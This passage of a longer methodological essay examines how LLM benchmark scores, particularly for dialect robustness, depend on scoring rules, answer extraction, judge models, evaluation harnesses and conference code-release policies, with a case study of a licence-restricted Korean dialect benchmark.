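In November 2026, Google researchers published *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that scores models by whole families of prompts. They tested 18 models on 136 families, each with one original prompt and three variants that require the same skill at similar difficulty. In one family, the original asks for the colour of the second letter of every word in a picture, and a variant asks for the third letter of each word on a neon sign. A variant's answer can differ from the original's, and 316 of the 544 prompts include images, so the exam tests more than linguistic variation.

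Each model answered every prompt six times. If c of the six answers were right, the probability that four of them, drawn at random, are all right is:

pass^4 = C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(n, 4) is the number of ways to choose four things from n. Six right answers give a score of 1, five give 5/15 (one third), four give 1/15, and fewer give 0. Multiplying the scores of the four prompts gives the family's score, called family pass^4, which estimates the probability that 16 answers (four to each prompt) are all correct. A single wrong answer out of 24 therefore cuts a family's score from 1 to one third.

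The top five models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try. Their family scores ranged from 80.5% to 92.4% and averaged 85.8%. The exam requires 16 right answers, so a model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, would score about 61% (0.97¹⁶). The actual average is close to the 88.5% (0.97⁴) that such a model would score if it answered each prompt only once.

The models scored much higher than 61% because a model that gets a prompt right once usually gets it right again. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 97.8% on single tries. Its score fell 0.3 points, to 97.5%, when it had to answer the same prompt correctly four times, and another 5.1 points, to 92.4%, when the other prompts in the family were added.

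Failures on different prompts in a family were almost independent. For the top 12 models, family scores were only 1.9 to 7.8 points higher than full independence would predict. Most of the fall from 97% to 86% therefore comes from requiring a model to pass all four prompts when each has a small chance of failure. Originals and variants were about equally difficult, so an ordinary robustness gap on this exam would be small.

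However, some prompts were much harder than others in the same family. In one spatial reasoning family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. Of the 108 answers to that variant, 78 were wrong, compared with 11 wrong answers to the other three prompts combined.

Kelly and colleagues kept only prompts that at least one model in a test panel had failed, so the scores also do not estimate everyday reliability. The scores do not show that people would do better, either, because nobody tested people on the variants. Human volunteers answered 90.8% of the original prompts correctly, which would imply a score of about 68% on families of four if their errors were independent. Family scores also magnify failures unrelated to understanding. Refusals in only 1.6% of runs lowered Claude Opus 5.5's family score by 4.4 points.

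### The minimum to publish

From the totals of 900 and 870, a reader can calculate the absolute and relative gaps, but not the consistency, McNemar's statistic or the family score. The model got 100 source items wrong, so it could have gained anywhere from 0 to 100 items, and its consistency could be anywhere from 97% down to 77%.

To let others calculate a different score, a team has to publish results for each item, linked to the source items. One row per answer is enough, with these columns:

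- a code for the source item
- a code for the version, and the kind of variation it contains
- the number of the run
- the answer that the evaluation code extracted
- whether that answer counted as right

The source-item code matters most, because without it nobody can match a variant's result with the original's. The run number lets readers separate the effect of wording from chance, and the extracted answer shows whether a model moved from one wrong option to another. Lunardi and colleagues published their models' predictions as well as the paraphrases, so anyone can calculate the average drop, which their paper omits. Even a team that keeps its questions private, as Google does with most of the exam, could publish such a table with codes in place of the text.

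## How the evaluation code changes the result

A results file marks each answer right or wrong, but a different evaluation program could mark the same reply differently. In *Finding Answers in Thought Matters*, Jo, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested five reasoning models on MMLU and used several methods to find the final answer in each reply. Under a strict rule that accepted only phrases such as "answer is X", Qwen3-8B scored highest. When the rule also accepted phrases such as "X is the answer", Qwen3-14B scored highest. Qwen3-32B, the largest of the five models, came second both times.

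Evaluation code can also exaggerate the robustness gap. If it misreads correct replies to variants more often than correct replies to source items, it lowers the variant score more, and the model looks less robust than it is.

### One answer's route through the code

The code first places John's question about the school trip in a prompt template. This fixed text includes an instruction, a request for a certain answer format, and perhaps a label such as "Question:". For chat models, software then adds markers that separate the user's message from the reply. Papers often print the instruction but leave out the labels, line breaks and markers. Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) cites a case in which Google reported 71.8% for Gemini on MMLU and outside researchers measured 65.22%, and says developers publish too little about their prompts for others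 to recreate them. A dialect benchmark should also state whether the template is in dialect, as it is in ReDial.

The prompt may then include worked examples. Papers usually report how many there are (five is customary for MMLU), but less often their order or the character that separates them. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) treats that character as a separate setting. The examples show the model a standard form of reply, and writing them in AAVE instead of standard English also exposes it to the dialect.

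The code then sends the prompt to the model with decoding settings such as the temperature. The program that runs the model also affects the scores, although papers almost never name it, according to Masoudian, Elchafei and colleagues (2026) in *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect*. They ran three small models in five such programs with random sampling switched off. Compared with the most direct program, Ollama changed the scores of Llama 3.2 1B by an average of 5.5 points over 14 measures, and LangChain changed them by 4.9. For Gemma 3 1B, no program changed the scores by more than 1 point on average. The programs differ in how they format prompts and round numbers, and Ollama also uses a converted copy of the model. All three models had about a billion parameters, so the effect on larger ones may be smaller.

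A token limit cuts off replies that run too long. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, between 2.8% and 6.8% of the replies that Jo and colleagues collected stopped before the model had finished reasoning. Papers tend to report the limit but not how many replies reached it. Robustness tests need that number separately for source items and variants, because confusing wording may lead to longer reasoning.

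The code must then find the answer in the reply. A paper may say only that it "extracted the final answer", but the rules can be intricate. For GSM8K, *In LLM Reasoning, there is Irrationality on top of Value Misalignment* (2026) looks for a number after four hash signs, then in a mathematical box, then after "the answer is", and finally takes the last number in the text. The code for MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options labelled A to J, first looks for "answer is" and a letter. *ABCD* (2026) describes later steps that accept a stray capital letter from A to J and, as a last resort, choose at random. The word "I" is in that range, so the published pattern would extract option I from "It's B, I reckon".

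Some replies match none of the extraction rules. In tests reported in *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026), pattern matching found no answer in 47.4% of Llama-3 3B's replies on MMLU-Pro, compared with 16.1% for the 8B model and 6.0% for the 70B model. Papers also often omit how they score these replies. Suppose a model answers 100 questions with ten options each, and 80 replies are right, 10 are wrong and 10 are unreadable. Counting the unreadable replies as wrong, as Jo and colleagues do, gives a score of 80%. Excluding them, as *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) does, gives 88.9%. Replacing each one with a randomly chosen option gives about 81%.

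Before comparing the extracted answer with the accepted one, the code normalises both by removing differences that should not matter, such as capital letters, commas and currency signs. Few papers list their normalisation rules, so a reader can't tell whether "$100.00" or "a hundred" would count as 100. In *Make Every Letter Count*, Litschko, Blaschke and colleagues (2025) asked models to translate Bavarian words into standard German. Some German words have two permitted spellings, such as "geografisch" and "geographisch", and the scorer rejected a few correct translations because the model's spelling differed from the accepted answer's.

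Finally, the scorer decides whether a reply matches the accepted answer. It may require identical strings, look for the accepted answer anywhere in the reply, or use a language model to judge. Scoring errors can raise or lower the result. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) found that faulty string matching in WebArena, a test of agents that use websites, overestimated performance by 5.2%. The paper also cites an analysis in which hidden assumptions about the answer format caused a 5.3% underestimate.

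### Correct answers that the scorer rejects

A question in dialect can draw a reply in a different form from the one the code expects. Suppose that a model solves John's problem three times and replies in three ways:

| Correct reply | Number after "The answer is" | Last number in the reply | What a person would read |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The school pays $150 and John has $50. The answer is $100." | 100 | 100 | 100 |
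| "John still short $100, 'cause he only got $50." | None | 50 | 100 |
| "He a hundred dollars short." | None | None | 100 |

Both rules accept the first reply and reject the other two, although the arithmetic is right every time. If a is the share of questions that the model answers correctly, and r is the share of those correct answers that the code recognises, then:

observed accuracy = a × r

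Suppose a model correctly answers 95% of the source items and 95% of their dialect variants, so the dialect does not lower its accuracy. Suppose also that the evaluation code never accepts a wrong answer, but recognises 98% of the correct replies to source items and only 90% of those to variants. The measured accuracies would be 93.1% and 85.5%, a robustness gap of 7.6 points caused entirely by the scoring code.

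It is unclear how often this happens in dialect benchmarks, and models don't necessarily answer dialect with dialect. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) compared the probabilities that six models assigned to different continuations of a text, and all six gave a higher probability to standard English, even after African American English. This tendency helps a model's score when the accepted answers are in standard English, but hurts it when they are in dialect, because a reply with the right content doesn't match their spelling or grammar. A model could also answer a casual question casually, without using dialect, and still omit the phrase "The answer is".

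The language of the input can affect whether models keep to a format. In *Dialectal Toxicity Detection*, Faisal, Rahman and Anastasopoulos (2024) asked three small models to rate offensive statements and return the ratings in a fixed computer-readable format. All three did so more than 92% of the time in English. In Bengali, Mistral-NeMo's share of valid replies was 46.5 percentage points below the best model's. These results compare languages and come from old models, so they don't provide an estimate for dialects of English.

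A hand check of the extraction code can detect the problem if the results are reported separately for each wording. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* checked 500 replies and found that extraction succeeded in 98.7% of them. In a benchmark with equal numbers of source items and variants, extraction could have the same overall success rate if it failed on none of the source items and 2.6% of the variants. That alone could create a gap of up to 2.6 points, about as large as o1's gap on ReDial.

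Some evaluations find answers more flexibly. *Reasoning Gets Harder for LLMs Inside A Dialogue* (2026) used a language model to extract answers, which was 95% to 99% accurate depending on the task, and then statistically corrected the scores for the remaining errors. Jo and colleagues gave each model its own reasoning back, followed by the word "Answer:", and read the short reply. Compared with the best extraction rule for each model, this raised Qwen3-32B's score from 82.1% to 87.1% and Qwen3-14B's from 83.8% to 85.0%, which put the larger model ahead. The method requires an extra call to the model, and the second answer sometimes differs from the first.

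### Two demonstrations from earlier benchmarks

Machine translation had the same problem years earlier. Its standard score, BLEU, counts how many short sequences of words in a machine's translation also appear in a human reference translation. The result depends on how the code splits both texts into words, for example on whether "rich-text" is one word or two. *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores* (Post, 2018) scored the output of a single translation system using three common ways of processing the text. The same German-to-English translations scored 31.2, 31.7 or 33.0 points, and ignoring capital letters raised the highest score to 34.2. Over twelve language directions, the difference between the highest and lowest scores from the three methods averaged about 1.0 point, more than the improvement many papers claimed.

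Post then tried to find out which method seven influential papers had used, and for four of them the answer was unclear. Even a test set's name could be ambiguous. The 2014 English-German set existed in two versions, one with 2,737 sentences and another with 3,004. To fix this, Post wrote SacreBLEU, which downloads the reference translations, processes them itself and prints a line listing every setting and the program's version number. Authors only have to copy that line into their papers, but three years later *Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research* (2021), a review of 769 papers, found that they often left it out.

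The second case concerns MMLU. In 2023, visitors to a public leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, noticed that Meta's LLaMA scored far lower there than in Meta's own paper. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* traced the difference to the evaluation code. Three programs were in use for the same questions:

- The benchmark's original code compared the probabilities that the model gave to the letters A, B, C and D and took the highest, even if the model would rather have written something else.
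- HELM, from Stanford, let the model write and required the correct letter.
- The Evaluation Harness, from the research group EleutherAI, compared the probabilities of the complete answers, each consisting of a letter and its text.

The prompts also differed slightly in their labels and opening line. These are four of the eight models that Hugging Face compared:

| Model | Original code | HELM | Evaluation Harness (January 2023) |
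|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6% | 63.7% | 48.8% |
| LLaMA-30B | 58.4% | 58.3% | 45.7% |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8% | 57.1% | 52.7% |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2% | 25.6% | 33.3% |

Falcon-40B ranked third on MMLU with two of the three evaluation programs and first with the other. The Evaluation Harness lowered LLaMA-65B's score by about 15 points and raised GPT-NeoX-20B's by about 7, so no fixed correction could convert one set of scores into another. Volunteers later changed the Harness's MMLU code to match the original code.

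Shared code has made large discrepancies less common, but they still occur. *dQwen3.5* (2026) used its own harness and compared the results with 18 published scores. The median difference was about 2 points, but two programming results differed by about 13. Dream-7B, for example, had a published score of 57.9% on HumanEval but scored 44.5% in the new harness. The paper attributes this to differences in how the replies were generated or processed. Even the median difference is as large as Gemini 2.5 Pro's average dialect gap on GSM8K.

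Differences can be even larger for agents, whose harness also provides tools and controls retries. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites scores for Claude Opus 4.5 of 45.9% in a standard harness and 55.4% in Anthropic's own on SWE-bench Pro, a test of software repair.

### Thirteen prompts for one dialect task

Litschko and colleagues' study of Bavarian shows how much the wording of the instructions alone can affect results on a dialect task. They gave nine models pairs of words, one Bavarian and one standard German, and asked whether the Bavarian word was a translation of the German one, an inflected form of a translation, or neither. They wrote 13 versions of the English instructions (the main text swaps this number with the one for the translation task) and tried each on 300 word pairs. They scored the answers with macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1, combines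 precision and recall for each of the three labels, and weights the labels equally.

The nine models' average scores over the 13 prompts ranged from 0.275 to 0.430, with a standard deviation of about 0.04. Each model's scores also varied between prompts, with a standard deviation of 0.08 to 0.15 and an average of 0.11. Changing the prompt on this task typically moved a score more than twice as much as changing the model.

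Five different prompts were each the best for at least one model, so the ranking of models probably changed with the prompt. Litschko and colleagues therefore chose the best prompt for each model before running the main test, where scores ranged from 0.332 to 0.567. The study has no matching task in standard German, so it measures the spread in a dialect score, not in a robustness gap. Using the same prompt for the dialect and standard German wordings would probably cancel some of the spread.

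Part of the spread comes from replies that the code could not use. In the main test, Llama 4 failed to give one of the three permitted labels in 43.8% of its replies, often because it wrote too much. The scoring code counted all of these as "neither", which is the correct label for unrelated word pairs. Llama 4 answered "neither" for only 13.8% of those pairs, but another 50.2% of its replies to them were unusable, so it received credit for 64.0%.

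In the translation task, a similar rule counted any reply longer than one word as an error, which brought a capable model's score close to zero. Mistral-123B averaged 0.5% over 21 prompts, and 93% of its replies broke the format. With the prompt chosen for the main test, which asked for the German form "with no additional explanation or formatting", it translated 49.3% of the words correctly. That prompt was almost certainly not among the 21, because it alone would have raised the average above 2%. Someone who tried only those 21 prompts would have concluded that the model knew almost no Bavarian.

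### When the judge reads the dialect too

String matching doesn't work for open-ended tasks such as writing a letter, so benchmarks often use a second language model as the judge. In their study of learner English and typing errors, Liu and colleagues checked how well such judges agreed with people. For MT-Bench, two members of the team rated 96 replies for helpfulness, correctness, depth and clarity on a scale from 0 to 5, and a third settled large disagreements. The rank correlation between their average ratings and the judge's overall scores was 0.44, where 1 would mean that both ranked the replies identically. The judge's scores differed from the human ratings by an average of 0.90 points.

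The effects the judge was supposed to measure are smaller than that. Learner-style rewriting lowered the four models' average MT-Bench scores by 0.19 to 0.47 points, and typing errors at the highest rate lowered them by 0.22 to 0.52. Random judging errors largely cancel out over many replies, but a bias toward replies in one condition does not.

The audit provides weak evidence of this. Compared with the human raters, the judge scored replies to clean prompts 0.37 points too high and replies to misspelled prompts 0.32 points too low. Taken at face value, this would add 0.69 points to the measured damage from typing errors, more than the whole drop for any of the models. But each condition had only 24 replies, and the sets were not matched by question. The human raters scored the replies to misspelled prompts higher (4.08 on average, against 3.29 for clean ones), so the samples probably differed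 in quality. For learner-style prompts, with or without typing errors, the average difference between judge and humans was close to zero.

For AlpacaFarm, the judge picks the better of two replies, and its choice matched the human verdict in 69 of 96 cases (71.9%). Agreement was 62.5% for learner-style prompts and 87.5% for prompts that combined learner style with typing errors, but each group again had only 24 cases.

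A judge that reads dialect may misunderstand the question or the reply, or may prefer standard language. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested reward models, which developers train to predict which replies people prefer. The models' predictions were on average 4% less accurate for African American Language than for mainstream English, and the models often ranked the dialect text lower. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) reviews earlier findings that judges give lower scores to text in languages with little training data and may favour familiar text. A model that answered a speaker of African American Language in the same dialect could therefore lose points for its wording, and the benchmark would record the loss as poor robustness.

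Models used as judges can give consistent verdicts that are still poor. The three that Faisal and colleagues tested were almost equally accurate on dialects and standard languages, with an average consistency score of 96%, but they matched human ratings of offensiveness only 49% of the time.

One precaution is to show the judge the source item instead of the variant, so that it can't misread the question. It is unclear from Liu and colleagues' description which one their judge saw. If the replies contain dialect, speakers of that dialect still have to check a sample from each condition.

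The choice of judge can also change the scores. In the original MT-Bench, GPT-4 grades each reply from 1 to 10 (*JudgeArena*, 2026), so the Harvard scores, which use a scale from 0 to 5, are not comparable with earlier ones even after rescaling. In *CARE-MH* (2026), newer GPT and Gemini models regraded replies from an existing mental health benchmark and consistently gave lower scores than the original judges. Scores can also vary between runs with the same judge. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) ran a judge-scored test of tool use 23 times in the same configuration, with results from 57.9% to 76.8%. That range includes variation in the agent's work as well as in the judging.

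### Faults that appear after release

The best measurements of what happens to evaluation code after publication come from benchmarks for coding agents. In Terminal-Bench 2.0, an agent attempts 89 tasks by typing commands into a computer, and a test program checks each result. People and language models had reviewed the tasks before release, but within months users had filed more than 50 defect reports. Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks as Software*, audited the benchmark and repaired 28 tasks, almost a third, in version 2.1.

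In 16 of the 28 tasks, the instructions didn't match the test, so the test could reject a solution that fully followed the instructions. In 12, something outside the benchmark, such as a software package or a website, had changed since release. Eight had unsuitable computing environments, for example with too little memory. Some tasks had more than one of these faults.

Buchanan and colleagues then ran 19 agents on both versions. The ranking barely changed (rank correlation 0.958), but agents moved by up to three places. The accuracy gain of over 10 percentage points given in the abstract describes the agents that gained the most (up to 12 points). The published per-task pass rates imply an average gain of about 4 points over the whole benchmark.

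Five tasks with mismatched tests accounted for most of the change. One requires a single file that works in both C and Python, and its pass rate rose from 5% to 80% once the test accepted valid solutions. Another repair lowered the pass rate for a typesetting task from 53.3% to 36.7%, because the old test had accepted wrong results.

A dialect benchmark with fixed questions depends on less outside software than Terminal-Bench, so external changes should affect it less, unless it uses a judge that a company can update or withdraw. Terminal-Bench's mismatches between instructions and tests are a closer parallel. An earlier repair by the company Z.ai added the tests' hidden requirements to the instructions, while version 2.1 more often changed the tests. Similarly, if a dialect benchmark's scorer rejects "a hundred dollars", a team could tell models to use digits or make the scorer accept words.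 Changing the scorer is usually better because it leaves the speaker's question unchanged.

Time limits affected scores by as much as many differences between models. More than half of the failed attempts on version 2.1 ended because time ran out. GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher in OpenAI's Codex harness than in Terminus-2, the benchmark's standard harness, but most of that difference disappeared when the agents had up to 32 times as long. For GPT-5.4 mini, the extra time reduced the gap from 30 points to 5, so the differences under the standard limit mainly reflected speed.

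### What two teams must fix to get the same number

Two teams that want to reproduce a score on the same variants have to agree on all of these settings:

- **Data:** the version of the source items and variants, and a list of any excluded items
- **Prompt:** the full text as the model receives it, including labels, line breaks, chat markers and any system instructions, and whether the instructions are in dialect
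- **Worked examples:** their text, order, separator and variety of language
- **Model:** the exact version and numerical precision, plus the date of testing if a company hosts it
- **Running software:** the name and version of the program that runs the model, and the hardware
- **Decoding:** temperature, other sampling settings, reasoning effort, random seed and number of runs
- **Limits:** the maximum number of tokens, the time allowed and the rules for trying again
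- **Extraction:** every pattern in the order the code tries it, which match it takes if there are several, and what it does with unreadable replies
- **Normalisation:** the treatment of capitals, punctuation, currency signs, number words and alternative spellings
- **Scorer:** the version of the code or, for a judge, the model version, instructions, scale and decoding settings, and whether it sees the source item or the variant
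- **Calculation:** how the code combines runs and variants into the robustness score

Even then, the two scores may agree only to within the noise between runs.

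## When a release should include code, and what else it should contain

Most of the settings on that list fit into a few small files. Research teams choose which of these files to publish, but the conferences that accept their papers set a minimum. For benchmarks of linguistic variation, the most relevant rules come from NeurIPS and the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), whose conferences published VALUE, Multi-VALUE, ReDial and EnDive.

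### The NeurIPS rule for 2026

NeurIPS has a separate track for benchmark papers, called Evaluations and Datasets. The track's call for papers (NeurIPS, 2026) requires code at submission when a paper's main contribution is "a reusable executable artifact" and reviewers have to inspect how it works to judge the scientific claims. Its examples are a benchmark suite, an evaluation environment, a data generator and a software tool. Analytical, empirical, conceptual or methodological papers without such an artefact may leave code out if they contain enough detail for a meaningful review, but NeurIPS strongly encourages releasing it anyway.

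NeurIPS (2026) gives reviewers slightly different instructions. In its reviewing guidelines, code is again mandatory for toolkits, platforms and data generators, and reviewers are told to reject an evaluation tool without code unless the authors have a convincing reason. But authors choose their paper's category, and in the category for benchmark design, code is only "strongly encouraged". Authors who omit it must explain why on the submission form, and reviewers decide whether they can assess the claims without it. A team could probably submit 1,000 handwritten AAVE questions without a scoring script, but would have to include the code if its main contribution were a program like *Multi-VALUE*.

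Most robustness benchmarks alter questions from public tests such as GSM8K. In its FAQ, NeurIPS (2026) also asks authors to make any code that modifies existing public datasets accessible and executable. If speakers rewrote the questions by hand, there is no such code to release.

The rules for data are clearer. In its hosting guidelines, NeurIPS (2026) recommends Harvard Dataverse, Kaggle, Hugging Face and OpenML, but accepts other sites if reviewers can reach the data through a link. Reviewers must be able to get both data and code without asking the authors for them. Liu and colleagues would not meet this condition because they offer their variants and model outputs on request.

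Each new dataset also needs a Croissant file, a description in a standard format that software can read. The four platforms automatically generate the part that records the dataset's name and licence, the location of the files and the meaning of each column. *Responsible AI metadata requirements for the Evaluations and Datasets Track NeurIPS 2026* (Vanschoren, Palla and colleagues, 2026) added a second part that authors must write themselves, covering known limitations and biases, personal information, social impact, intended uses, and the origin and processing of the data.

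Some of these fields suit dialect benchmarks well. Authors have to name the real-world concept that the data should measure and provide evidence that the data measure it. A team using *Trans-EnV* would have to explain why a program's Arabic-style English should represent the English of Arabic speakers. Another field covers the annotators' instructions, quality checks and level of agreement. But the field for source datasets identifies only the original test, such as GSM8K, not the source item behind each variant. For synthetic text, authors must document "the seeds or prompts used or the synthetic data generator used", so a team could name its generator and leave out the prompts.

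NeurIPS can desk-reject a paper, meaning reject it without a full review, if the Croissant file is invalid or reviewers cannot reach the data or code. The data and code had to be final by the paper deadline, 6 May 2026. If a dataset later changes in a way that invalidates the reviews, NeurIPS may remove the paper from the conference, so a team that discovers damaged variants in June takes a risk by repairing them. Accepted authors must make their data and code public, with documentation, by the camera-ready deadline, when the final version of the paper is due. If the dataset is still private then, the paper may be left out of the proceedings.

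### The 2025 rule and ACL policy

A year earlier, NeurIPS (2025) required dataset and benchmark code with every submission to the track, then called Datasets and Benchmarks. The rule became more flexible when NeurIPS widened the track to include critiques of existing evaluations, negative results and studies of method, some of which involve no reusable code. Other rules became stricter in 2026. The additional metadata are now compulsory, and authors normally have to hide their names from reviewers, which was optional in 2025.

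ACL asks for much less. Its conferences share a reviewing system, ACL Rolling Review, which encourages authors to submit software and data but treats them as optional supplementary material. Authors must also complete a checklist that covers licences, speakers' consent and pay, and the versions of any software packages. They may answer "no" if they give a reason, but incomplete or misleading answers can lead to desk rejection. Since the EMNLP conference in 2025, accepted papers have included the completed checklist as an appendix (ACL Rolling Review, *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices*, 2025), so readers can look up what a team answered about consent even if the main text doesn't mention it.

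ACL Rolling Review asks its reviewers whether the code and data will become public, whether the authors justify any decision to withhold them, and whether reviewers can see them in the meantime. Reviewers don't have to run the code or check the data. NeurIPS reviewers must verify that mandatory code is accessible and executable. NeurIPS advises them to run it in an isolated environment because nobody has checked it for security problems.

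### How often benchmarks come with working code

Surveys of the field suggest that voluntary release leaves large gaps. *Reproducibility in NLP* (2023) analysed 10,405 checklist responses from four language-technology conferences in 2020 and 2021. Researchers said they would make their code public for only about half of the submissions. Reviewers also rated submissions with newly collected data as less reproducible, a difference that missing checklist answers did not explain. *BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024) assessed 24 AI benchmarks against 46 good practices and found that most did not make their results easy to replicate.

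A more recent survey, *Benchmark of Benchmarks* (2026), examined safety benchmarks for language models and found data for 87% of them. It found runnable scripts for 68%, but only 39% had code that ran without changes. For another 29%, the code ran only after users modified it, and any modification could affect the score. A further 10% had scripts that did not run. The survey also warns that if a release omits version details, users may later have trouble restoring compatible software. Safety benchmarks may differ from dialect benchmarks, but both often depend on the same libraries and hosted models.

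Compulsory rules seem to improve access, though they don't guarantee that reviewers inspect the data. After the 2025 conference, NeurIPS reported that more than 80% of accepted papers had used one of the four preferred platforms. In a survey answered by 155 of the track's 2,680 reviewers (about 6%), 77% found the datasets easy to access, about 10% had difficulties, and 11% judged the paper without inspecting the data. Less conscientious reviewers were probably less likely to answer. At first, 11.9% of the metadata files lacked a licence. Without one, other teams don't know whether they may correct the variants and publish the new version.

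### Five kinds of benchmark

The NeurIPS rule covers only whether reviewers must see the code. What other people will need to use the benchmark three years later depends on how the team made the variants and scored the replies.

| Design | Indispensable | Useful | What fails without the indispensable parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variants written by people, with multiple-choice answers | Source items as edited, variants, answer options and accepted answers, the link between each pair, the full prompt, and an exact scoring rule | Evaluation code, writers' instructions, raw outputs | Nobody can recreate the texts, and two teams may score the same reply differently |
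| Rule-based generator | Generator code and word lists, package versions, random seed, frozen variants | Speakers' judgements of each rule, a log of the rules applied to each item | Outsiders cannot trace a bad variant to its rule, correct the rule or convert new questions |
| Generator built on a commercial model | Frozen variants, full prompts, the model's version and settings, dates of use | The code that sends the prompts, rejected drafts | The test is lost once the company changes or withdraws the model |
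| Open answers scored by an automated judge | The judge's version, instructions and scale, all replies and verdicts, human ratings of a sample from each condition | Evaluation code, scores from a second judge | Readers cannot separate the tested model's errors from the judge's |
| Corpus that nobody may redistribute | Item identifiers or hashes of them, a digest of each text, a rebuild script, scoring code | Trained models if the licence allows them, results for each item | Licence holders cannot assemble the same test |

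The texts and a written description can be enough only in the first design. If every question has four options, the description can say that the scorer takes the first letter from A to D after "The answer is" and counts any other reply as wrong. Another programmer could implement this in minutes. But the description has to be complete, because three programs scored LLaMA-65B up to 15 points apart on the multiple-choice questions in MMLU. Publishing a short script is easier than writing a complete description, so there is rarely a good reason to withhold the script. To repeat the study with new speakers, another team would also need the instructions given to the writers.

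When a team builds a benchmark with a rule-based generator, the code is much of the team's contribution. Readers can spot a faulty replacement in the released text, such as VALUE's "def" for "probably", but they need the word list and the program to correct it throughout. A paper's description of the rules would not be enough, because the fault is in a single word pair.

The code is less useful when the generator relies on a commercial model, because it may do little more than send a prompt to a company's server and save the reply. NeurIPS would still classify it as a data generator and require it, but other teams most need the saved replies. For example, the paraphrases that Lunardi and colleagues published will still be usable after OpenAI retires GPT-4o mini.

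An automated judge creates the same dependence when replies are scored. If a team publishes all the replies, others can score them again with a newer judge. If it also publishes the judge's verdicts, readers can check the published score even if they can't reproduce it. The table also lists human ratings as indispensable because the MT-Bench judge in the Harvard study differed from human raters by more, on average, than the drops it was supposed to measure. ACL reviewers already have to ask whether a team validated its judge, which they can't find out by rerunning the judge's code.

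### Why a generator needs its frozen outputs

The NeurIPS hosting guidelines exempt contributions that are "an executable environment/codebase rather than a static dataset". If a team took this to mean that a generator alone is enough and released no variants, it would satisfy the code rule, but readers might soon be unable to check the paper's results.

The danger is greatest when a company withdraws the underlying model, but an ordinary software update can also change the test. Suppose a new version of a parser alters 30 of 1,000 dialect variants. If a model got all 30 right before and gets them all wrong now, its accuracy falls by 3 points, which is more than Gemini 2.5 Pro's average dialect gap of 2.1 points on GSM8K. Two teams using the same generator a year apart could therefore report different robustness gaps for the same model, and neither could find out why without the old variants.

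The team can also use the frozen variants to test the generator. Before release, they can install the program on a clean computer, convert the source items again and compare the new variants with the frozen ones. If the generator is rule-based, the two sets should be identical, and any difference means that someone corrected variants by hand, used another package version or forgot to record a random seed. If the generator uses a language model, some differences are normal, but the number of differences is worth publishing because it indicates how much the benchmark depends on one run.

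Recording the versions helps, but it doesn't preserve the packages themselves. For a small generator, the team can also store the software environment as a container, a file that bundles the program with the libraries it needs. This doesn't work for a model that runs on a company's servers.

### A benchmark without its texts

Some teams are not allowed to publish the texts. The Korean platform AI Hub offers collections of conversations in five regional dialects but restricts their redistribution and export. *Metric-Construction Coupling Inflates Measured Synthetic Dialect Recovery* introduced KoDialectBench, which Hyojung Han built from these collections, in September 2026. The benchmark contains 1,000 items, 200 from each region, and tests whether a model can turn dialect into standard Korean, identify a speaker's region and write in a given dialect.

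The provider confirmed to Han in writing that the licence allows publishing models trained on the conversations if the release names the datasets, credits the provider and does not include the data. The licence does not allow publishing the conversations themselves or anything that merely extracts, edits or converts them. This rules out releasing the scorer's lexicon, a list of regional word forms that Han extracted from labels in the corpus. The provider also regards storage on a foreign platform as export, so the items cannot be uploaded to Hugging Face.

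The release therefore contains no dialect text. For each item it lists the region, some statistics on length and two codes. One is a one-way hash of the item's identifier, a fingerprint that is easy to calculate from the identifier but hard to reverse. The other is a digest, a similar fingerprint of the text. Someone with a licensed copy of the corpus can rebuild the benchmark from these:

1. Calculate the hash of every identifier in the corpus and keep the 1,000 items whose hashes match the published ones.
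2. Calculate the digest of each selected text and compare it with the published digest. If even one character differs, the digests will not match.
3. Run the released script that extracts the lexicon from the corpus, and compare the result with a published checksum, a fingerprint of the whole file.
4. Test a model on the items and score its replies with the released code.

Han wrote an automatic test with eight parts to check that the release met these conditions. One part copied the released files into a temporary folder and ran the scoring code there, to confirm that it worked without Han's own project folder (the repository). It passed, but Python had loaded the scoring code from the repository, which was still on the list of folders it searches for code. The test would therefore have passed even if an essential file had been missing from the release. Han discovered the mistake with a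 negative test, which checks whether a test fails when it should. The corrected version runs only the copied files.

Teams with no licensing problem can make the same mistake. A program often works on its author's computer because of a file the author has forgotten about, and this may be one reason so few of the surveyed benchmarks ran without changes. The simplest precaution is to have someone outside the team download the release onto another computer and follow the instructions.

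The scheme has drawbacks. People without a licence can't read the questions, so they can't judge whether the dialect sounds natural or whether an accepted answer is wrong. The benchmark also depends on AI Hub. If the provider corrects a spelling in the corpus, users can tell from the digest that the text has changed, but they can't restore the old version from it. If the provider withdraws the corpus, new users won't be able to rebuild the benchmark. Han also had to withhold the program-generated training data, because readers could have recovered pairs of dialect and standard words from it. The planned release includes two trained models, so others can at least test those.

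KoDialectBench would not fit easily within the NeurIPS rules, which don't allow a private dataset to be a paper's main contribution. The rules permit controlled access only for the public good, as with sensitive medical data, and not to keep data behind a transfer agreement. Han could submit the rebuild script and scoring code as a tool that uses an existing dataset, but reviewers without a licence could not run it on the real items. Adding a few invented sentences in the same file format would let them check that it works.

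### Objections to requiring code from everyone

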